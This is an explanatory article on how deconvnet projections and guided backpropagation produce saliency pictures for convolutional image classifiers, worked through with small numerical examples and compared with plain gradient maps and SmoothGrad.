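# Deconvolutional Visualisation and Guided Backpropagation in Convolutional Networks

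## Convolutional networks, gradients and saliency maps

Deconvolutional visualisation and guided backpropagation are two methods for finding out what a convolutional neural network, the standard image-recognition program of the 2010s, responds to in a photograph. Both start from one number inside a trained network and work back, layer by layer, to the pixels. They produce a picture the size of the original that highlights the pixels that affected that number. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced the first method, the deconvnet, in 2013. A year later, Jost Tobias Springenberg, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Thomas Brox and Martin Riedmiller got sharper pictures by changing one rule in the backward pass, and named their version guided backpropagation. Researchers have argued since then about how much these pictures reveal about the network rather than merely redrawing the photograph.

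Both methods are variations on the derivative, which is also what engineers use to train such networks in the first place.

### From pixels to scores

To a computer a grey photograph is a grid of numbers, one brightness per pixel, and a colour photograph is three such grids, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before, and ends with one score for every class it can name. Any single place in the network that outputs a number is a unit, and the number it outputs for a given image is its activation. Nine pixels are enough to show every step:

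```
0  1  2
3  4  5
6  7  8
```

Convolution slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works through this very case with a filter whose top row is 0, 1 and whose bottom row is 2, 3. In the top-left corner the filter covers the pixels 0, 1, 3 and 4, and the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43. A filter usually carries a bias as well, a constant that the layer adds to every sum. With a bias of −30 the four outputs become

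```
-11  -5
  7  13
```

and this grid is the filter's feature map. The bias works as a threshold, so that only patches which match the filter well enough come out positive.

Training sets the weights by adjusting them over many labelled pictures until the right class tends to get the highest score. A filter uses the same weights at every position, so one that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. On a colour image, the filter covers all three channels, so a 3×3 filter has 27 weights (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). In later layers, a filter covers all the feature maps of the previous layer.

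The network then applies the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which turns −11 and −5 into zero and leaves 7 and 13 unchanged. Without it, any number of stacked layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Max pooling then shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small region. Here the region is the whole 2×2 map, so 0, 0, 7, 13 becomes 13. The position of that maximum, here the bottom right, is called the switch. The rest of the forward pass doesn't use the switch, but the backward pass does.

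Real layers apply many filters side by side. Suppose the toy network has a second filter that responds to dark patches. Its top row is 0, −1, its bottom row is −1, 0, and its bias is 5. Its feature map is 1, −1, −5, −7. The ReLU leaves 1, 0, 0, 0, and pooling keeps the 1 from the top-left corner.

A fully connected layer finishes the job. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of all its inputs, with no sliding. Give the toy network two classes, cat and dog. Cat has the weights 0.5 and −1 for the two pooled values, dog has 0.5 and −2:

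- cat: 0.5 × 13 − 1 × 1 = 5.5
- dog: 0.5 × 13 − 2 × 1 = 4.5

These raw scores are called logits. A last function, the softmax, raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, giving probabilities of 0.73 for cat and 0.27 for dog.

A working network differs from this one mainly in size. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examined a network with five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by fully connected layers ending in 1000 logits. The network was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs.

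### Running the derivative backwards

The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. If the bottom-right pixel brightens from 8 to 8.1, the first filter's response in that corner rises from 13 to 13.3, and the cat logit rises from 5.5 to 5.65. The logit changes 1.5 times as much as the pixel, so the derivative is 1.5.

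Repeating this for every value in a 224×224-pixel colour photograph would take about 150,000 runs through the network. Backpropagation finds all the derivatives in one backward pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the derivatives along each chain of steps and adds the products when several chains connect the same two points.

The backward pass for the cat logit starts with a 1 at the logit and carries numbers down through the network. These numbers are the backward signal, and each type of layer has its own rule for computing them.

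- Fully connected: multiply the signal by the weights. The first pooled value receives 0.5 and the second −1.
- Max pooling: hand the whole signal to the position of the switch, and zero to the rest. The losing entries had no effect on the output, so a small change in them has none either.
- ReLU: let the signal through where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward run, and block it where the input was negative. The record of which inputs were positive is the forward mask. The sign of the signal itself makes no difference here, and the −1 passes as freely as the 0.5.
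- Convolution: spread each entry of the signal over the pixels that the filter covered, in proportion to the filter's weights, and add up wherever patches overlap. Simonyan and colleagues write this as a convolution with the flipped filter.

In the toy network the first filter sends 0.5 times its weights to the bottom-right patch, which gives those four pixels 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The second sends −1 times its weights to the top-left patch, giving 0, 1, 1 and 0. Together:

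```
0    1    0
1    0    0.5
0    1    1.5
```

The 1.5 in the corner agrees with the experiment of nudging the pixel. Training runs the same procedure, except that it needs the derivatives with respect to the weights and can stop before it reaches the pixels. (The deconvnet comes very close to this calculation too, and departs from it only at the ReLU.)

### The gradient map

Simonyan and colleagues turned the grid of derivatives into a picture. Their argument starts from a model far simpler than a network. If the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S(I) = w·I + b, then the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is nothing like that over the whole range of possible images. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a straight-line approximation holds:

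S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to I, taken at I₀.

For the toy network w is the grid above. Multiplying it by the nine pixels and adding gives 25.5, and b is −20, which together make the cat logit of 5.5. (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification*, give b as the score at I₀. That would be right only if the formula multiplied w by the change I − I₀.)

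The map discards the sign of each derivative. For a grey image, each pixel gets the absolute value of its derivative. For a colour image, it gets the largest absolute value across the three channels, so a pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 for red, green and blue gets 0.9. A bright spot therefore shows that a pixel can change the score, but not whether increasing that pixel's value would raise or lower it. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ordinary photographs. They suggested, plausibly, that this is because a dark ball on a bright ground and a bright ball on a dark ground produce derivatives of opposite sign, though both are balls. They also had to cap the few most extreme values, because otherwise a map could be almost entirely black.

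In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues ran a rough test of whether the maps locate the object. They took the pixels with the top 5% of map values as samples of the object and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation program used the colours of these samples to outline the object, and they entered the resulting boxes in that year's ImageNet localisation contest. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test set, while the winner, which had trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%. The result is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, and it would be hard to explain if the maps carried no information about where things are, although some of the success is due to the segmentation program.

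The map measures sensitivity, which is an odd thing to want from an explanation. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use the example of a car detector, where the gradient relates to the question "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than to what makes it a car. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A sensitivity map can highlight the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels could bring more of the rooster into view and so raise the score.

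The gradient map can also miss a pixel that matters. If the top-middle pixel of the toy image rises from 1 to 3, the straight-line formula predicts a cat logit of 7.5, but the true value is 6.5, because the second filter outputs zero once that pixel reaches 2. From then on the pixel's derivative is zero, so the map shows nothing there. Yet cat and dog are now tied at 6.5, and darkening this one pixel back to 1 would put cat ahead. This is called saturation, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists it among the basic defects of the gradient map.

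Gradient maps of real photographs are usually speckled, with bright dots scattered over the object and much of the background. Smilkov and colleagues described them in 2017 as "typically visually noisy", and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes them similarly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as an open question whether the speckle comes from the network or the method. Much of the appeal of guided backpropagation was that its pictures lacked the speckle.

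### Three questions about a unit

People use pictures like these to try to answer at least three different questions: what activates a unit in general, what activated it in a particular image, and why the network predicted a particular class.

Simonyan and colleagues looked for what excites a unit in general, rather than in a particular photograph. They started from a blank image and used the derivative to adjust its pixels repeatedly, making S(I) − λ‖I‖² as large as possible. The second term penalises extreme pixel values, and λ sets how heavily. The result is a synthetic image, a sort of caricature of the class. A single synthetic image can be misleading. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit whose synthetic image resembles the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. A more varied set of synthetic images, some without eyes, suggested that the unit responds to fur texture instead,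 and the real photographs that excited it included one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

What excited a unit in a particular image can be much narrower than what excites it in general. The same article describes another unit that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In a photograph of a car park with no animals, only the cars can have excited it. Saliency maps, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation are about the particular image. Each takes one image and one unit, and marks pixels in that image. A dozen such pictures for the same unit may suggest what it responds to in general, but that inference rests on only a dozen images and depends on which ones are chosen.

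The map of a single logit can't show why the network chose one class over another, because it leaves out the other classes' logits. In the toy network, the cat map is brightest at the bottom-right pixel, where its value is 1.5. But the dog logit has the same derivative there, so brightening that pixel raises both logits equally and leaves the probability of cat at 0.73. Brightening the top-middle pixel from 1 to 1.1 raises the cat logit by 0.1 but the dog logit by 0.2, so the probability of cat falls to 0.71.

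Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) showed in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that two networks can give the same probabilities for every image and still have completely different gradient maps. Adding any function g of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but it shifts every logit's gradient by the gradient of g. The maps of ordinary networks are nevertheless orderly, which Srinivas and Fleuret found puzzling. They suspect that training, as a by-product, makes each logit track what images of its class look like.

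In ordinary networks too, raising a class's logit does not always make the network more likely to choose that class. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated a 2022 experiment on nine networks, changing the pixels of each image very slightly in the direction of a gradient. Using the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit, but to raise the class's probability and the network's accuracy they needed a contrastive gradient, which subtracts the gradients of the rival classes, weighted by how strong each rival is.

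Eriksson and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM, a method that draws a coarse heat map from the gradients at a late convolutional layer, on bird photographs where the second most likely class had a probability above 10%. The heat maps for the top two species looked much alike when computed from logits but were nearly complementary when computed from probabilities. The researchers kept only the regions marked in favour of the second class and blurred the rest. This raised that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability from 0.29 to 0.46 with the logit map, and to 0.76 with the probability map.

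*CASE* (2025) compared five Grad-CAM-family methods across four network designs and found that most failed to distinguish competing classes on the same image. To address this, *DiffGradCAM* (2025) proposes taking the gradient of the difference between logits instead of the gradient of a single logit. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation, as originally described, start from one unit and make no such comparison.

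## How the deconvnet projects an activation back to pixels

The deconvnet began as part of a method for learning from unlabelled photographs, about three years before anyone used it to examine a classifier. Its name, switches and way of running filters backwards all come from that work. The ReLU applied during the projection back to pixels came later, and accounts for the difference between the deconvnet's pictures and the gradient map.

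### From learning features to probing a classifier

A classifier turns an image into feature maps. In 2010 Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks*, worked in the opposite direction: they looked for feature maps that would add up to a given image after passing through a set of filters. For a grey image y, they wanted maps z₁ to z_K and filters f₁ to f_K such that

z₁ ∗ f₁ + z₂ ∗ f₂ + … + z_K ∗ f_K ≈ y

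where ∗ stands for convolution. Each non-zero entry in a map stamps a copy of its filter onto the image at that spot, scaled by the entry. There are far more unknowns here than pixels, so countless sets of maps would do. Zeiler and colleagues chose the set that minimises

(λ/2) ‖z₁ ∗ f₁ + … + z_K ∗ f_K − y‖² + |z₁| + … + |z_K|

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the image. The second adds up the absolute values of all the map entries, so it favours reconstructions that use few stamps. λ sets the balance between the two. Recovering the maps from the image is a true deconvolution, the same kind of problem as sharpening a blurred photograph. The researchers used techniques from image deblurring to solve it.

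They stacked three such layers, with 9, 45 and 150 feature maps, and trained one model on unlabelled pictures of fruit and vegetables and another on unlabelled city scenes. The first layer learned edges, the second learned corners, T-junctions and curves, and the third learned larger arrangements such as boxes and sets of parallel lines.

This model had no pooling, and so no switches. Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, added max pooling between the layers so that the upper ones could describe larger structures. But pooling discards the position of each maximum, which is awkward for a model that has to rebuild the image. Their solution was to record the positions in switches. If F stands for convolution with a layer's filters, and U for unpooling, which puts each pooled value back at its switch and fills the other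 places with zeros, then the reconstruction from the third layer is

ŷ = F₁ U₁ F₂ U₂ F₃ z₃

If the switches are held fixed, every step in this chain is linear, so the reconstructions from separate activations add up to the reconstruction from all of them together. Negative values pass down the chain in the same way as positive ones.

The 2011 model also produced the first pictures of the kind this method is now known for. Zeiler and colleagues took the strongest activations in the fourth layer and projected each one back to pixels separately. For a photograph of a woman, the second strongest activation produced little besides her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and the third produced mostly hair. However, they had trained this network to reconstruct images rather than classify them.

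In January 2013, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applied the same procedure to a small trained classifier with three convolutional layers. Its description includes unpooling and transposed filters but mentions no ReLU in the projection back to pixels. The method got its lasting form that November, when *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used it on an eight-layer classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The deconvnet served "just as a probe of an already trained convnet". It learns nothing and has no weights of its own, because it uses the classifier's filters.

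### What "deconvolution" means here

By 2013, the procedure still convolved with the transposed filter but no longer solved a deconvolution problem, so the name had become misleading.

Take a row of five pixels and the filter (1, −1), which subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour. The filter fits in four positions, and a matrix F can hold all four subtractions, one per row:

```
1  -1   0   0   0
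0   1  -1   0   0
0   0   1  -1   0
0   0   0   1  -1
```

Going forward, the network multiplies the five pixels by F and gets four responses. For the pixels (2, 1, 4, 3, 0) these are (1, −3, 1, 3). Transposing F turns its rows into columns, and the transposed matrix Fᵀ takes four numbers to five. If the four numbers are r₁ to r₄, the result is

(r₁, r₂ − r₁, r₃ − r₂, r₄ − r₃, −r₄)

This is the stamping operation again, which is the same as the convolution with a flipped filter in the gradient's backward pass. For an image, the filter is flipped both vertically and horizontally.

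The filtering in this example has no true inverse. Adding 10 to all five pixels leaves the four responses unchanged, so no operation can recover the original pixels from them. Zeiler and Fergus nevertheless wrote in their November 2013 preprint that the transposed filters "invert" the filtering, and changed this to "approximately invert" in the 2014 conference version.

### The algorithm

The deconvnet first needs an ordinary forward pass. In a layer with input x, filters F and bias b, the network computes

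- the responses, c = Fx + b
- the activations, a = max(c, 0)
- the pooled values, p(i) = the largest a(j) in region i, with its position j stored as the switch s(i).

The user then picks one activation to examine, keeps its value and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. The resulting feature maps are the starting signal R. The deconvnet then undoes the layer's three operations in reverse order.

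1. Unpool. Move each entry of the signal to the position of its switch and put zeros everywhere else: R_a(j) = R_p(i) if j = s(i), and 0 otherwise.
2. Rectify. Set negative entries to zero: R_c = max(R_a, 0).
3. Filter. Apply the transposed filters: R_x = Fᵀ R_c.

The result R_x has the same shape as the layer's input, which is the output of the layer below. The deconvnet repeats the three steps in each lower layer until it reaches the pixels, skipping unpooling in layers that don't pool.

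Zeiler and Fergus's classifier pooled over 3×3 regions that overlapped at their borders, so one activation could be the maximum of several regions. Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) gives the general formula, in which such a position receives the sum of the signals from all those regions. The classifier also contained contrast normalisation, which evens out the strength of responses across feature maps. The deconvnet leaves this operation out, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the omission has only a minor effect on the pictures.

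Zeiler and Fergus justified the rectification step by reasoning that the classifier's feature maps are never negative after the ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. This makes sense if the signal is an estimate of the feature maps, but less so if it is meant to show how each unit affects the chosen activation, because some units lower that activation. The choice also rested partly on how the pictures looked. In a footnote to the 2014 version, they report that using the forward mask in place of the backward ReLU made the pictures "significantly less clear".

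### One activation, step by step

The row of five pixels is enough to follow the whole procedure. With no bias, the forward pass gives:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 2, 1, 4, 3, 0 |
| Responses to the filter (1, −1) | 1, −3, 1, 3 |
| After the ReLU | 1, 0, 1, 3 |
| After pooling in pairs | 1, 3 |

The switches point to the first entry of the first pair and the second entry of the second pair. Suppose the activation of interest is the 3.

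Setting the other pooled value to zero leaves (0, 3). Unpooling moves the 3 to its switch, the last of the four positions, giving (0, 0, 0, 3). Rectification changes nothing, because no entry is negative. Filtering then stamps 3 × (1, −1) onto the last two pixels, and the projection is

(0, 0, 0, 3, −3)

The projection marks only the fourth and fifth pixels, which is correct because the drop between them produced the 3.

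Without the switch, the deconvnet would have no record of which position in the second pair held the 3. If it put the 3 in the first position, unpooling would give (0, 0, 3, 0) and the projection to pixels would give (0, 0, 3, −3, 0). The pattern is the same, but it now lies on the small step from 4 to 3, which produced a response of only 1. In a deep network such errors would accumulate, since each layer passes its misplaced signal to the one below.

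The projection gets the position right but not the size. Feeding (0, 0, 0, 3, −3) back into the network as an image gives a last response of 3 − (−3) = 6, twice the starting activation.

The projection contains the filter's own pattern, scaled by the activation, so its values do not measure how much each pixel contributed. This differs from Zeiler and Fergus's description of the structures in a projection as weighted by their contribution to the activation. In this example, the response of 3 is 1 × 3 from the fourth pixel plus −1 × 0 from the fifth. The fifth pixel contributed nothing, but its projected value is −3, the same size as the fourth pixel's 3.

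### Comparison with the derivative

The deconvnet's procedure closely resembles the backward pass for the gradient map. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues worked out the relation by comparing the two procedures one layer type at a time. In the table, R is the signal arriving from the layer above, X is the layer's input during the forward pass, and K̂ is the flipped filter. The expression 1(X > 0) equals 1 where X is positive and 0 elsewhere.

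| Layer | Derivative | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | R ∗ K̂ | R ∗ K̂ |
| Max pooling | R goes to the position of the maximum | R goes to the switch |
| ReLU | R · 1(X > 0) | R · 1(R > 0) |

The first two rows match exactly, since the switch is by definition the position of the maximum. Only the ReLU rule differs. The derivative zeroes the backward signal where the unit was inactive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet zeroes it where the signal itself is negative, whether or not the unit was active.

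The two rules give different results in two situations. If a signal of −5 reaches a unit whose input was 2, the derivative passes the −5 and the deconvnet passes 0. If a signal of 5 reaches a unit whose input was −2, the derivative passes 0 and the deconvnet passes the 5.

The cat-and-dog network of the previous section, whose cat logit has a weight of −1 for the second filter, gives an instance of the first disagreement. The derivative of that logit was

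```
0    1    0
1    0    0.5
0    1    1.5
```

The deconvnet, starting from the same 1 at the logit, meets the −1 at the second filter's ReLU and sets it to zero, so only the first filter's stamp reaches the image:

```
0    0    0
0    0    0.5
0    1    1.5
```

The top-middle and middle-left pixels are missing from the map, even though brightening either one raises the cat logit. Brightening them weakens the response of a filter that lowers the cat logit, and the deconvnet leaves out this kind of influence.

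The second disagreement depends on pooling. After unpooling, the signal sits only at the positions of maxima, and a maximum is positive unless every unit in its region was inactive. In a layer that pools, the switches therefore already exclude most of the inactive units that the forward mask would zero. But Zeiler and Fergus's classifier didn't pool in its third and fourth layers, so there the deconvnet can pass a positive signal through units that were inactive for the photograph.

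When neither disagreement arises, the projection is the derivative multiplied by the starting activation. This holds in the five-pixel example, where the derivative of the last response is (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) and the projection is three times that. The factor affects only the brightness of the picture, because doubling the starting activation doubles every value in the projection.

Simonyan and colleagues called the two ReLU rules "slightly different" and presented their own method as a generalisation of the deconvnet because it can start from any layer, including the final logits, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had started from convolutional layers. The derivative method can start from more layers, but this doesn't make the deconvnet a special case of it. In the 2014 version of their paper, Zeiler and Fergus added a comparison of the deconvnet procedure to backpropagating a single strong activation,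 and listed the ReLU rule and the missing contrast normalisation as the two differences. Mahendran and Vedaldi later found that the change in the ReLU rule, which they called seemingly innocuous, has a very large effect on the pictures.

The derivative's backward pass is linear in the signal, even though the network itself isn't, so the gradient maps of two units add up to the gradient map of their sum. The 2011 reconstructions had the same property, but rectifying the backward signal removes it. Suppose one unit sends a signal of 5 to some ReLU and another unit sends −3. If the units are projected separately, 5 and 0 pass through, for a total of 5. If they are projected together, only 2 passes through. Zeiler and Fergus describe it as a general shortcoming of their method that it shows a single activation and not the joint activity of a layer. Adding up many single pictures doesn't solve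 this, since the sum generally differs from the picture that the activations would produce together.

### What the picture takes from the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi put the deconvnet and the derivative into a common scheme based on the information each backward step needs from the forward pass. Filtering needs none, because the filters are the same for every image. Unpooling needs the switches. The derivative's ReLU rule needs the forward mask, whereas the deconvnet's needs only the signal being passed backward. For a given unit in a given network, the image therefore affects a deconvnet picture only through the switches and the size of the starting activation, which sets the overall brightness.

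Two different images can therefore have identical projections. If the five pixels change from (2, 1, 4, 3, 0) to (2, 1, 4, 8, 5), the responses become (1, −3, −4, 3). The pooled values are still (1, 3) and the switches are unchanged, so the projection of the 3 is still (0, 0, 0, 3, −3).

A switch records where the maximum was but not how large it was, so it holds much less information than the values being pooled, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note. But the layer sizes that Zeiler and Fergus give for their classifier imply 342,880 switches per photograph, each pointing to one of nine positions, while the photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. Many of those switches must be redundant, and a single activation uses only some of them, but they can still hold a good deal of the photograph's layout.

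Two experiments give an idea of how much the pictures depend on the pooling positions. In the January 2013 work on stochastic pooling, the network picked an entry from each pooling region at random, normally with a probability proportional to the entry's size. Projections of a horse photograph made this way looked like those from max pooling, apart from small local distortions. When Zeiler and Fergus gave every entry an equal probability instead, almost all of the structure disappeared, especially when they did so in the lower layers. This suggests that the positions matter, but the draw also decides which value the network passes upwards, and that value will often be zero, so the test doesn't separate the loss of positions from the loss of values.

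A cleaner test in Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), changed only the unpooling. Zeiler reconstructed images from the 25 strongest activations in a layer of the 2011 model under different switch settings. The true positions gave sharp images. Spreading each value evenly over its region blurred them, and putting it in the centre made them jittery. A classifier using the reconstructed features also became less accurate. In that model the switches recorded both the position of the maximum and which of several neighbouring feature maps held it, and losing this information severely deformed the objects. The model had no ReLU on the way down, so the result applies to the 2013 deconvnet only by analogy, though unpooling works the same way in both.

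Zeiler and Fergus concluded in 2013 that the projection resembles a small piece of one photograph because the switches are specific to that photograph. They also warned against taking the projection for a sample from the model. The 2010 network could produce samples because it was a generative model. It made new pictures by drawing features at random, in the proportions in which they had occurred during training, and projecting them down to pixels. The deconvnet has no such procedure and has to start from a real image.

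Outside the special cases above, the projection isn't a derivative either, so its values can't be read as rates of change. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, only the true derivative has an immediate interpretation among the variants they compared. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe the deconvnet's output as an "imputed version" of the gradient. They had a practical reason to look for another rule. Their network had no max pooling, so it had no switches, and without switches the deconvnet failed to produce recognisable pictures from the higher layers.

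## How guided backpropagation changes the backward pass

Guided backpropagation came out of a 2014 study in which Springenberg and colleagues examined which parts of an image classifier are necessary and found that max pooling is not.

### A network without max pooling

Max pooling shrinks feature maps, and so does a convolution with a stride of 2, whose filter moves two positions at a time instead of one. Springenberg and colleagues replaced each pooling layer with such a convolution. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, their best design had an error rate of 9.74% with max pooling and 9.08% without it. Because the new layers also added weights, the researchers trained another version with both the extra convolutions and the pooling. Its error rate was 9.31%, so the pooling itself made little difference. A larger network with twelve convolutional layers and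 no pooling misclassified 41.2% of the ImageNet validation photographs. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reported 40.7% in 2012 for a network with six times as many weights.

The deconvnet can still run on such a network, because the transposed filters spread each entry of the signal over fixed positions and the backward ReLU works as before. But without switches, every photograph produces the same picture of a given unit, only brighter or dimmer.

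In the lowest three layers this was an advantage, since one picture per filter was enough to show what it had learned. Edge detectors, which usually appear in the first layer of an image network, appeared only in the third. Springenberg and colleagues explained the deconvnet's failure in the higher layers by the range of patterns that a unit responds to. A unit in a low layer responds to more or less one pattern, which can be drawn from the filters alone, but a unit in a higher layer may respond to a dog's head facing left or right, near or far, and no single image excites it most. The backward pass then needs information from a particular photograph to reconstruct one of these patterns.

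The ordinary derivative already includes information from the forward pass, because its ReLU rule uses the forward mask. Guided backpropagation adds this mask to the deconvnet's rule.

### Three rules for the ReLU

As before, X is the input to the ReLU and R is the signal from the layer above. The last three columns of the table show what each method passes down in three cases.

| Method | Rule | X = 2, R = 5 | X = 2, R = −5 | X = −2, R = 5 |
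|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R · 1(X > 0) | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R · 1(R > 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Guided backpropagation | R · 1(X > 0) · 1(R > 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All other layers follow the ordinary rules of the derivative. Mahendran and Vedaldi found the same combination independently and called it DeSaliNet.

Springenberg and colleagues dropped negative signals because they wanted to show what had activated a unit. A negative signal marks a lower unit that reduces the activation being examined. The sign of the signal comes from the layers above, and this extra guidance gave the method its name.

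That reasoning is exact only at the first ReLU the backward pass reaches. Below it, R is no longer a derivative, because guided backpropagation has already removed some of the signals that should have gone into it. Suppose a unit feeds two units in the next layer, each with a weight of 1, and the signals at those two units are 2 and −3. The true derivative for the lower unit is −1, so raising its value lowers the activation being visualised. Guided backpropagation has deleted the −3, so the lower unit receives 2, and this signal passes as if raising the unit's value would raise the activation.

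The forward mask does the job that the switches did in the deconvnet. Springenberg and colleagues write that the pattern of active ReLUs "substitutes the switches". A unit in a high layer now gives different pictures for different photographs, because the photographs activate different units below it. The mask records only whether each unit was active, but the first layer of the twelve-layer network alone has more than a quarter of a million units. In their experiments, guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches.

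The finished map can still contain negative values, because the last step of the backward pass multiplies the signal by the first layer's filters, which include negative weights, and no ReLU follows that step.

### An example with three hidden units

Take a network with two pixels, three hidden units and one score, and no biases. The pixels are 1 and 2.

| Hidden unit | Weights on the pixels | Input to ReLU | Activation | Weight in the score |
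|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0, −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| C | −1, 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The score is 2×3 + 1×0 − 1×1 = 5. A backward pass that starts with a 1 at the score brings the signals 2, 1 and −1 to the three units. B was inactive, and C has a negative signal. The three methods therefore differ in which units they let through:

- Gradient, through A and C: 2 × (1, 1) − 1 × (−1, 1) = (3, 1)
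- Deconvnet, through A and B: 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (0, −1) = (2, 1)
- Guided backpropagation, through A only: 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2)

Multiplying each map by the pixels and summing the products gives 5 for the gradient, 4 for the deconvnet and 6 for guided backpropagation. The gradient total equals the score, as it always does in a ReLU network without biases. The guided total includes only A's contribution and omits C's, which was −1. The deconvnet total also omits C's contribution, but includes −2 for B, which the ReLU had blocked in the forward pass.

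The guided map also gets the relative influence of the pixels wrong. It gives the two pixels equal values, but raising the first by 0.1 raises the score by 0.3, while raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.1. Half the error is at the first pixel, which raises the score partly by weakening C. The guided map leaves out this kind of influence, as does the deconvnet.

A network can be built entirely from influences of this kind. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT, gives an example in which the output is 1 − h and the only hidden unit is h = max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂). While the inputs sum to less than 1, raising either one raises the output by the same amount. But the backward signal at h is −1, so the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both assign the inputs zero. Once the inputs sum to more than 1, h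 is inactive and the gradient is also zero.

The guided map can also change when the function doesn't. If we add two hidden units to the three-unit network, both equal to the first pixel, and give them weights of 100 and −100 in the score, their contributions cancel for every image. The score and its gradient, (3, 1), stay the same. But guided backpropagation lets the 100 through and blocks the −100, so its map changes from (2, 2) to (102, 2). It therefore lacks the property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls implementation invariance, which requires two models that compute the same function to get the same attributions. A trained network is unlikely to contain a pair that cancels exactly, but large positive and negative contributions that partly cancel are fairly common.

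So the guided map shows the routes by which active units support the chosen activation and leaves out the routes that oppose it. That may be what someone wants when visualising the pattern that excited a unit, but the map is less suited to explaining a score, which also depends on what lowered it.

### What "noise" means

The same network and image always give the same gradient map, and each value in it is the correct derivative for that image. People usually justify guided backpropagation by saying it removes noise from this map, but that "noise" is not random error.

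The speckle might still be uninformative in another sense. Smilkov and colleagues suggested in 2017 that the derivative fluctuates so sharply that its value at one image is a poor guide to its value at nearly identical images. They moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy with a random change too small to see. The network's classification never changed, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

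In the cat-and-dog network, the derivative for the saturating top-middle pixel drops from 1 at a brightness of 1.9 to 0 at 2.1. Both values are correct, but neither describes well how the output responds to brightness changes in that neighbourhood. A deep ReLU network has an enormous number of these abrupt changes in the derivative.

Smilkov and colleagues also allowed that the speckle may be accurate, with the network really relying on scattered pixels. Both accounts could be true. If the score does change abruptly with particular pixels, the map is accurate in showing them, though this may not help a person looking for the object.

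### Averaging and thresholding

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [M(x + ε₁) + … + M(x + εₙ)]

where M is the gradient map and each ε is a fresh grid of random numbers from a normal distribution. They got the best-looking results when the standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. For the top-middle pixel at 2.1, the average comes out a little below a half if only that pixel varies, since nearly half the copies fall below 2.

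Unlike guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad does not change the rules of the backward pass. If the gradient maps keep their signs, their average estimates the true gradient of a smoother function, which is the network's score averaged over noisy versions of the image. The map is therefore accurate for this smoothed score, and how well it describes the original network depends on how much the two functions differ.

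Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found that SmoothGrad gave more coherent maps than the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on images with a uniform background, where SmoothGrad helped most. Adding noise to the training images also made the maps cleaner. This suggests that at least some of the speckle depends on the function the network has learned, since the backward rules were the same. The researchers called their explanation a conjecture and noted that averaging might sharpen maps for other reasons.

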